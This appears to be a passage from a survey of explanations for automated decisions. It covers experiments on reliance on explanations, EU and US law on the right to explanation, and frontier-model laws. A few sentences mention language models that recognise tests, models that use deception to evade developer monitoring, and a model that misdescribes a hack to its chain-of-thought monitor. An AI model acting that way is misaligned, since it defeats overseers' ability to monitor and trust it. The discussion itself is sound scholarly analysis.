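*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment, meaning the researchers published their analysis plan beforehand. They gave 308 people factual questions that most people get wrong, each with an answer from an AI system that was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

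| What came with the AI's answer | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Averaged over both kinds of answer, explanations still raised people's accuracy from 44.5 to 47.7 percent. Accuracy was highest, at 52.6 percent, when people were given sources without explanations, although they clicked on a source only about 28 percent of the time.

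A few explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One was for the answer that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it included populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People were more often right when the explanation contained a contradiction like this. Better models will presumably produce fewer of these contradictions, so their remaining mistakes may be harder to notice.

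Making explanations more persuasive did not improve people's decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was right roughly 70 percent of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the three styles significantly changed how accurate people were. Neutral explanations made people follow the predictions significantly more often, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations had less effect on how often people followed the predictions, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

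The type of explanation may matter more than its style. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems too difficult for them to solve, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong. The rates below follow from the paper's accuracy figures.

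| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's chain of thought | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only in part. People who read the chain of thought accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy equalled that of people who read both sides. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which they call false trust, was highest among people who saw no explanation. Arguments on both sides look promising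 because only they clearly lowered the acceptance rate for wrong answers in this sample, but the six-point drop rests on about 100 judgements from each group of 25 people and could easily be chance.

Another idea is to show users the separate assessments behind a recommendation. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with an AI system that considered both photographs and technical specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the system was right 75 percent of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. People nevertheless followed the advice more often when they saw that the assessments agreed. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy, but again by making people follow the advice more often, which helps when the system is usually right.

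Warnings have had limited success too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a trial in which 400 people saw a language model's advice with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or in a form that only implied the answer. Each measure reduced over-reliance in some settings, but the measures generally did not improve appropriate reliance. A person who distrusts all advice also follows less of the correct advice.

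The most favourable recent evidence for explanations comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up to the 2024 meta-analysis. AI agents searched for experiments with generative AI, found 420 suitable papers and analysed them. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (*p* = 0.002). The analysis was exploratory, the agents may have made mistakes, and experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. Even if the association is real, explanations could have persuaded people to agree with the AI more, which can improve their results when the AI is better at the task than they are.

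### When an explanation gives people something to check

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the research on explanations and reliance conflicting, and cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations seemed to help people use AI support more efficiently. The findings probably conflict because explanations differ in how easily people can check them. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's ability to verify a claim themselves predicts their reliance better than whether they receive an explanation.

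The results above mostly fit this view. Readers could divide Brazil's population by South America's, and could see for themselves that a book review was unfavourable. They could not check reasoning about physics they had never studied, although the chain of thought seems to have helped them a little even there. For a loan officer, "missed payment on 3 March" is a more useful explanation than "weak repayment profile", because the officer can open the file and see whose payment it was.

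These experiments tested people who receive advice, and their results may not apply to an applicant who wants to contest a refusal. She has a strong motive to look for mistakes and is well placed to notice them, but an explanation that only makes the refusal sound reasonable may lead her to give up a good appeal. To find out whether explanations more often help applicants find mistakes or discourage good appeals, an experiment would have to give people wrong decisions about themselves and count how many they successfully challenged. Measuring their satisfaction would not be enough, since people can be satisfied with a convincing explanation of a wrong decision.

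### The argument from performance

If explanations so often fail to help users, perhaps hospitals should stop asking for them and test whether an AI system works. Medicine already does this with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, and why it works is still uncertain.

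Plausible explanations have led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. More of them developed cancer and died than in the control group, and the researchers ended the trial early.

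The argument from performance draws a general lesson from such cases. Patients need treatment that works, and careful tests are better evidence of that than a theory of why it should work. Where tests have established that an opaque model is accurate, a hospital should be free to use it. Insisting on a less accurate model that people can read would then harm patients. If an opaque model diagnoses 95 percent of patients correctly and a readable one 92 percent, choosing the readable one means 300 more wrong diagnoses for every 10,000 patients. (Rudin would question whether there is usually such a gap.)

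Durán and Jongsma similarly base trust in medical AI on its reliability, which people can establish without seeing inside it. Robbins calls explicability a misdirected principle, because the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on the kind of system that makes it. He adds that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that anyone who knew this could program the rules by hand instead of using machine learning.

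His last point is hasty. A lender may know that income and missed payments are acceptable considerations and religion is not, without knowing how many points to deduct for a missed payment. Machine learning can estimate the points, and the lender can then use an explanation to find out whether the model also relies on something unacceptable.

The comparison with drugs also sets a higher standard than many AI systems meet. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, while a test of a model's accuracy usually measures only whether its predictions match existing records. The pneumonia network did well on that kind of test despite the dangerous pattern it had probably learned about asthma. The nearest equivalent of a drug trial would have been to admit some patients on the network's advice and others in the usual way, and then compare deaths. Such a trial might have exposed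 the fault, but only after patients had come to harm, whereas the doctors who saw the readable rule found it without harming anyone.

A trial would also have to test the model together with the people who use it. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary model improved clinicians' accuracy by only a few points, while the biased one reduced it by much more. A slightly less accurate but readable model could therefore lead to better treatment if doctors used it more wisely. That would be a good reply to the argument from performance, but experiments so far give it little support, so preferring a readable model for this reason requires a trial as much as preferring an opaque one does.

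### A model that fails at one hospital

Suppose researchers test a diagnostic model on 1,000 patients at each of ten hospitals. It is right for 95 percent of patients at nine of them and 65 percent at the tenth. Its average accuracy is 92 percent, but it misdiagnoses 350 patients at the tenth hospital, compared with 50 at each of the others.

The argument from performance holds in this case, because a test can reveal the problem even if nobody understands the model. The tenth hospital needs to know how the model performs on its own patients, and a check of 100 of them would probably turn up about 35 mistakes instead of the expected 8. The hospital should repeat the check from time to time, because its patients and equipment will change.

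Small groups are harder to test. Suppose the model does badly only with a rare condition that the hospital sees ten times a year, and gets two of the ten patients wrong. A model with a true error rate of 8 percent would still make two or more mistakes among ten patients about 19 percent of the time. The hospital might have to wait years to tell a fault from bad luck. Information about how the model works could help much sooner, for instance by showing that it relies on a scanner setting that technicians change for these patients.

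That information should probably go to someone validating the model, not a doctor with a patient waiting. Clinicians who saw explanations of single cases did not reliably overcome a biased model's influence. The doctors who questioned the asthma rule, however, were judging the model itself and looking at a pattern that covered every patient. This comparison is only suggestive because it rests on one episode and one experiment, but it would explain why the same technology can be useful for auditing a model but disappointing when doctors are treating patients.

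Explanations need local testing as well. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined a model that assesses how skilfully surgeons handle a needle. The researchers scored the reliability of its explanations for two groups of surgeons who operated on prostates of different sizes. On data from the institution where they trained the model, the explanations scored 0.54 for the first group and 0.47 for the second. At a second hospital they scored 0.63 for both, so a developer who checked only there would have found no bias. At a third they scored 0.58 and 0.63, which put the first group at a disadvantage.

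### When there is no agreed right answer

Researchers can measure the accuracy of decisions only when they know the right answers, so Bansal and colleagues chose reviews for their experiments that were clearly positive or clearly negative. Many important decisions can't be scored this way because their right answers are in doubt.

Suppose two patients need the same donated kidney. One would probably gain ten years of life and has waited one year. The other would probably gain seven years and has waited six. A hospital can test how accurately a model predicts survival, but no test can establish whether three more years of life should count for more than five more years of waiting. If the hospital trains a model on past allocations, a high score on matching those allocations will show only that the model agrees with the people who made them.

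The argument from performance still applies to part of this decision, since a poor prediction of survival would be a bad basis for it under any view of fairness. The hospital also has to say how it weighs years gained against years waited, and justify that choice. It can do so even if nobody can explain how the model predicts survival. But if the model makes the whole allocation, it makes that trade-off internally, and the hospital cannot defend the trade-off without identifying it. The case for a readable rule is therefore stronger for the allocation than for the prediction.

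Loans raise a different difficulty, because there may be a right answer that the lender never learns. It finds out whether the applicants it accepts repay, but not whether those it refused would have repaid, unless it lends to some of them anyway. A model that wrongly refuses everyone who has recently moved house could therefore have an excellent record among the customers it accepts. Drug trials avoid this problem by also following the control group.

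### Whether to ask more of machines than of people

Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard of transparency because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. When people justify a decision, they describe their aims and beliefs, not how their brains work. On this view, explanations of automated decisions should be of the same practical kind.

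Patients in a clinic often differ from those in a drug's trials, so doctors use judgement they may be unable to explain to adjust treatment for age or other illnesses. Two equally qualified doctors may reach different conclusions from the same file. Experiments on reliance suggest that human explanations can also mislead. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which people's explanations led listeners to agree even when the explanation was wrong. The expert-written explanations in their own study did not significantly improve accuracy.

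Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Scale is one consideration in their favor. If one doctor in fifty wrongly thinks that asthma protects people from pneumonia, the mistake affects her own patients, and a colleague may notice that she treats them differently. If fifty hospitals use one model with the same fault, the fault affects patients at all of them, and comparing the hospitals would not reveal it.

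A model is also much easier to examine than a person. An auditor can submit the same file a thousand times, changing only the patient's race or age. A doctor would soon recognise the file, and might answer more carefully because she knew she was being watched. Some language models also recognise tests, so this advantage is only partial. Researchers can inspect a network's internals too. When an inquiry takes little effort and could prevent serious harm, it is reasonable to insist on it, even if the same inquiry would be impossible to carry out on a person.

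None of this conflicts with the symmetry thesis. A refused applicant can have the same claim to reasons whether a loan officer or a model made the decision, even though the lender has a further duty to test the model in ways that it cannot test a loan officer.

The extra demands can still do harm if they keep a better system out of use. Without AI, the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Suppose a well-tested model made half as many mistakes, but a hospital rejected it because nobody could explain its outputs. Patients would be left with less accurate doctors whose judgement was also partly opaque. Demands for local trials, altered test files and continued monitoring are easier to defend, since a good model can meet them. A long probation for a model would hardly be a double standard, because hospitals also supervise new doctors for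 years before trusting them, whatever their examination results.

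## What the law requires to be explained, and why

A lender or employer that has tested a model thoroughly may still break the law if it cannot tell people why it refused them. Some legal duties to explain exist so that a refused applicant can object, and others so that staff can use a system properly or governments can watch for dangerous models. The aim of each duty largely determines who receives the explanation and what it must contain.

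### The argument over the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

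Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to tell people about such decision-making around the time it obtains their data, and Article 15 lets people ask for this information themselves. All three articles use the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to an explanation appears only in recital 71, in the regulation's preamble.

Goodman and Flaxman started the argument in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They predicted that the new law would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them.

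Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining one decision. When an organisation first obtains someone's data, it has not decided anything yet, so under Articles 13 and 14 it can only describe the system. Article 15 repeats the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, so they thought it too required only a description of the system, even if someone asked after the decision. Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision reached, but recitals are not binding. The European Parliament had proposed putting a right to such an explanation into the binding text, but the final version left it out.

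In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles objected that this gave too little weight to the word "meaningful". The GDPR gives people a right to contest automated decisions, so information is meaningful only if it helps them do that. They also doubted that explaining a system can be separated from explaining its decisions. Someone who knows the lender's formula and her own data can work out that she scored 5 points, and why. This is a good reply for simple systems, but with a neural network, a general description of the system ("we consider your income and payment history") would tell a refused applicant almost nothing about why she was refused.

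A credit agency could argue that Article 22 did not apply to it because it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. The bank could then say that it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, which concerned a German agency whose score had led a lender to refuse someone credit. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

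### A phone contract at ten euros a month

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled most of what remained in dispute. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the Court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated credit assessment by the company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not be relied on to pay.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told her. It had told her a score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the company had done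 enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK then took the city to court.

The Viennese court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's minimum list included CK's data, the formula, the value the company had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

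There was good reason to check the explanation CK had received. It indicated that her credit standing was very good, yet the actual assessment had rated her unable to afford €10 a month, so the explanation either was false or described a different calculation.

In the case referred by the Viennese court, the Court of Justice first interpreted the word "meaningful". Translations of the GDPR variously call the information useful, relevant or important, and the Court decided that these senses complement one another. It found that the information's main purpose is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons. The Court therefore held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and its result.

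The Court's reasoning is close to Selbst and Powles's. The Court used recital 71 to interpret an article that can create a right, though Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right that the recital cannot do so by itself.

According to the Court, the explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. In effect, the law requires the explanation to be faithful, so a plausible account of how credit agencies usually work would not be enough. If the actual assessment of CK differed from the equally weighted result the company reported to her, the company has to explain the difference.

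The company does not have to disclose its algorithm. The Court cited European guidelines under which an organisation should find simple ways to tell people the rationale or the criteria for a decision, without necessarily revealing the full algorithm. Disclosing a complex formula or describing every step would not be enough, because an explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Our lender's one-line formula would probably meet this requirement, since most applicants could follow it, but a list of a neural network's parameters would not. The Court added that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining.

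The Court suggested how a company might explain an opaque model's decision when it can neither hand over the model nor plead that nobody understands it. It said that the Viennese court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is very like the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017, which a company can give without explaining how the model works internally.

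It is less certain whether a counterfactual is enough on its own. The Court also said that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. If the lender tells our applicant only that another year at her address would have got her the loan, she will not learn that it counted a missed payment. If that missed payment was another customer's, she might wait a year for a loan she should have had at once. The Court pointed out that a different part of Article 15 lets people see their data and check its accuracy. An applicant who wants to contest a decision should use both rights, because the copy of her data shows the missed payment and the explanation shows that it affected the decision.

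### When the explanation is a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would compromise a company's trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow this general exclusion, because a member state cannot decide in advance how to resolve every conflict between secrecy and access.

A company that claims a trade secret must instead give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the comparison scores on the expert's list. Protecting secrets can justify withholding part of the information, but according to the preamble to the GDPR, it should not justify withholding all of it.

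This is a sensible compromise, since someone independent can check whether the company's explanation is true even if the applicant never sees the formula. The company no longer judges its own claim to secrecy. But the applicant must first take the dispute to an authority or a court, and then trust its judgement.

More than five years after CK won in Austria in October 2019, she obtained a ruling on how the Viennese court should interpret the law. Few people would litigate for that long over a €10 phone contract. Her case fits Edwards and Veale's warning that a right to explanation leaves most of the work to individuals, although later applicants can rely on the ruling without repeating her litigation.

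### The AI Act, and what the EU has changed

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two duties that are easy to confuse. The first, in Article 13, is owed to deployers, the organisations that use a system. Developers must design high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants, so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and human oversight. This information is meant to help a bank, for example, use its model well. Article 13 does not give a refused applicant a right to it.

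Article 86 gives people affected by a decision, such as loan applicants, a right to an explanation. It covers most kinds of high-risk system and applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so a lender still has this duty when a loan officer signs the refusal. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. It is also less specific than the right CK won, so a lender could describe the system's role without saying what would have changed the result.

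The two articles depend on each other in practice. A bank that buys its scoring model can hardly explain the main elements of a refusal if the developer has not told it how to interpret the scores.

The EU has postponed the first of them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July, moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the delay may not apply to it directly. A lender could still argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Even if an applicant defeated that argument, the lender might not yet have the information it needed from the developer to explain its decision.

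In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed, separately, rewriting the start of Article 22 of the GDPR so that it lists when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. The new wording would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for lenders to automate refusals, but applicants would keep the right to contest them, on which the Court based the right to an explanation.

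### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled Americans who are refused credit to specific reasons, partly because having to state reasons makes it harder for lenders to discriminate, and partly so that applicants can correct mistakes or improve their chances. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons. They cannot say only that the applicant did not meet their internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

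The official commentary on Regulation B adds that if a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives must be factors that the system actually scored. Our lender therefore could not cite the size of the loan, which its formula does not include. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the commentary's example, it may write "length of residence" instead of saying that she had not lived at her address long enough. She would then learn which factor mattered, but not how much longer she would have to stay, or why length of residence matters to the lender.

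Lenders also have some choice over which reasons count as the principal ones, because the commentary accepts several methods. For example, a lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose our lender's averages are as follows.

| | Income | Years at address | Missed payments | Total |
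|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our applicant | 6 | 3 | −4 | 5 |
| Average of all applicants | 9 | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| Average of applicants who only just passed | 6 | 8 | −8 | 6 |

Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest behind on missed payments, by 4 points. Compared with those who only just passed, she falls behind only on years at her address, by 5 points. The lender could therefore lawfully send a letter giving either reason, but only the one citing missed payments would prompt her to check whose payment it was. The same freedom to choose a reference case makes feature attributions ambiguous, and here the regulator has expressly allowed it.

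Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that refused someone because of a credit report to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. That will help if the missed payment is in the agency's report, but not if a clerk entered it in the lender's own records.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, said in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use a model for credit decisions if the model is too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the sample form if it did not reflect the real one. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

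The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Regulation B still requires specific reasons and has no exception for complex models, so a lender that told a court it could not explain its own model would have as weak a defence as before. But the withdrawal removed the clearest official statement that complex models are not exempt, and lenders may reasonably expect less scrutiny from the Bureau.

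### Colorado's new law

Outside lending, most Americans whom a company turns down have had no comparable right to be told why. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required reasons in many more areas, but it never took effect. In May 2026, the state replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, though many insurers and hospitals are wholly or partly exempt.

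The new act reaches further than the GDPR in that it applies whenever a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), points out that having a human review every output does not exempt a company. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a manager who receives several hundred applications, lets an AI tool rank them and interviews mainly the top-ranked candidates. The manager chooses whom to hire, but the ranking may still bring the decision under the act.

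The act requires less of an explanation. Within 30 days of refusing someone, a company must describe the decision and the technology's role in it in plain language. It must also explain the person's rights and how to request more information, such as the system's name and the types and sources of data it used. None of this is a reason for the decision. An employer could apparently comply by writing that an automated score counted for half of its decision, without saying what lowered the score.

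Officials tried to fill this gap with rules. The first draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), from August, would have required companies to state the principal reasons specifically. As in Regulation B, referring to internal standards would not have been enough. If a reason rested on an inference, the company would have had to identify the inference and the data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, an employer has to tell someone that it rejected her because of her socioeconomic status, which it inferred from her job history and where she lives. If a reason rested on a risk score, the company would have had to disclose the score. A tenant might learn, for example, that she had to pay a double deposit because a system had rated her likelihood of damaging the property at 82 out of 100.

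Several employers rejected Kyle Behm after personality tests, and he learned his result only because a friend told him. The draft would have required an employer that relied on such a score to disclose it and the personal data behind it, whereas the act, read literally, would have required the employer only to tell him that a test had played a part and how to ask for more information.

The draft would also have limited which systems companies could buy. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* notes that an employer could not have used a tool for decisions about jobs in Colorado if its supplier could not produce the principal reasons behind an individual output. The federal bureau had taken essentially the same position on credit before it withdrew its circulars.

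The Department revised the draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions still went beyond the act. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked for stronger rules. The Chamber's kind of objection has some force against a duty to give reasons, since the legislature listed what companies must disclose and left reasons out. But the legislature also asked for rules that ensure "meaningful and understandable information", and it is hard to see how a refusal without reasons provides that.

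The Department adopted final rules in November, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). It had revised the disclosure duties before then, so the August wording is evidence of what officials wanted but not a reliable guide to what companies must now do. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the adopted rules cover existing loans as well as new ones, and set out when a company may decline to have a human review a decision.

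### What a refused applicant can do in Colorado

After receiving the notice, a refused applicant can ask how to correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. If our lender were in Colorado, she could have another customer's missed payment removed from her file, but she could not demand a correction to the score itself, because the act excludes opinions, predictions and scores. The lender would have to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

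The act requires more of the review than of the notice. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and may not default to the system's output. She must also have enough information to understand the principal factors the system used to produce that output. So the act expressly entitles the reviewer to something close to an explanation, while the applicant has to rely on the rules for one. This makes some sense if the aim is to catch errors, because the reviewer can act on what she learns. But she will not know that the missed payment belongs to someone else unless the applicant, who does know, has a reason to mention it.

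A company in Colorado may withhold a trade secret from the applicant as long as it tells her that it is doing so. The act does not require the company to submit the secret to a court or regulator to decide whether the claim is justified, as the Court of Justice requires in the EU. The applicant cannot sue under the act either. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he acts, if he thinks it can be fixed. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post, so a complaint like CK's would be hard to pursue on that budget.

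Enforcement may also start late. xAI, which develops the Grok models, is challenging the act in federal court. Moore & Van Allen report that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to seek an injunction, and that the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. He has also said that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber complains that this statement does not bind him, while an applicant might worry that this focus excludes an honest mistake in her file.

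Public agencies seem to be exempt from the act, even though it lists public benefits among the decisions it covers. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that a letter accompanying the October draft described state and local governments as exempt and encouraged them to comply voluntarily. If that is right, the act would not cover a state agency that ran an averaging algorithm like the Australian one. Welfare claimants may have other rights under administrative law, but the exemption is odd because government agencies have the strongest duty to explain their decisions.

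California's privacy regulations, whose rules on automated decisions also start to apply on 1 January 2027, are closer to the GDPR. According to Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026), people can ask for a plain-language explanation of a system's purpose, its logic and how the company used the output. With some exceptions, they can also opt out of automated decisions on matters such as loans and jobs. But these rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply to a lender, for example, if a loan officer knows how to interpret the score, considers the other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

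The same refusal could therefore fall under the Colorado act and outside the California rules. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different. The experiments on reliance suggest that Colorado's is better, since people who review AI recommendations often follow wrong ones, so a human's involvement is not good evidence that the system had little influence. The California rules do at least take into account whether the human reviewed the output properly, but the company has to assess this first, and it has an obvious interest in finding that the review was adequate.

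### Laws for the developers of frontier models

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are a different kind of law. They require companies that develop the most capable models to make disclosures or undergo audits, and they mainly address large-scale harm.

Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk roughly means the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

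Neither the California nor the New York law requires anyone to explain an individual decision. The laws also do not prescribe how a developer should look for faults inside a model, so a company may monitor chains of thought, study the network's activity or rely mostly on behavioural tests, as long as it discloses what the law requires. This is close to the approach Amodei favoured in 2025.

California developers must report incidents in which a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that increases catastrophic risk. Evidence about a model's reasoning may therefore still matter legally, because a developer that looks only at the model's actions could miss such an incident and so not report it.

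SB 53 also lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. They must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An official could ask for it later, but outsiders who want to check a developer's reasoning are in much the same position as CK before she went to court.

If a California lender built its scoring tool on one of these models, the public could read how the developer had assessed the risk of a catastrophe. An applicant who wanted to know why the lender had refused her would still have to rely on the federal credit rules from the 1970s or, if no loan officer had properly reviewed the score, on the state's new privacy regulations.

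## Which framing should govern evaluation and regulation

Existing laws require explanations for several different purposes, so a company can satisfy one law and still leave someone without an answer. The three framings differ on which purpose should set the standard.

| Framing | Who is owed the explanation | What makes it good | How to test it | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Decision subjects and the public | People can use it to contest decisions, plan, or hold an institution to account | Give people wrong decisions and count how many they get corrected | Faults that nobody is in a position to complain about |
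| Safety | Developers, auditors and anyone who can stop the system | It exposes dangerous behaviour that ordinary tests miss | Plant faults and count how many investigators find | A person's claim to reasons when the system works as intended |
| Integrity | Anyone who needs to verify a conclusion | It lets them trace the path from values and evidence to the conclusion | Repeat and vary cases, and check the records for tampering | Whether the values are acceptable |

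An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that showing that a chain of thought is faithful does not show that a monitor can use it to catch misbehaviour, or vice versa. For example, a model that announced a hack and then misdescribed it would alert the monitor but mislead the engineer.

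### How far apart the researchers are

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. By its scores, 95.4 percent of the papers did neither. Of the other 163, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing their disagreements, 59 bridged the fields, and 32 attacked the other field's approach.

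About a fifth of the ethics papers and a third of the safety papers mention the other field only in passing, and the 95.4 percent includes them. Many of these papers did not need to cover it further, since a paper on detecting corrupted data can be useful to a lender without discussing anyone's rights.

The smaller counts are less certain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the model's classifications by hand. Their agreement with the model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns. Where they disagreed, they read the model's reasons and changed their scores if they found the reasons persuasive. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but reading the reasons may have made them more inclined to agree. If 5 percent of the papers in the disengaged group were misclassified, the number of engaged papers would roughly double, but more than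 90 percent of papers would still be disengaged.

Ethics and safety researchers both worry about opacity, but they study it with different methods. Ethics researchers look at cases where the explanation of an automated decision is missing, inappropriate or impossible to act on. Safety researchers mostly study the internals of neural networks to understand, monitor and control models. In this collection, only ethics papers discussed a lack of recourse, and only safety papers discussed monitoring chains of thought.

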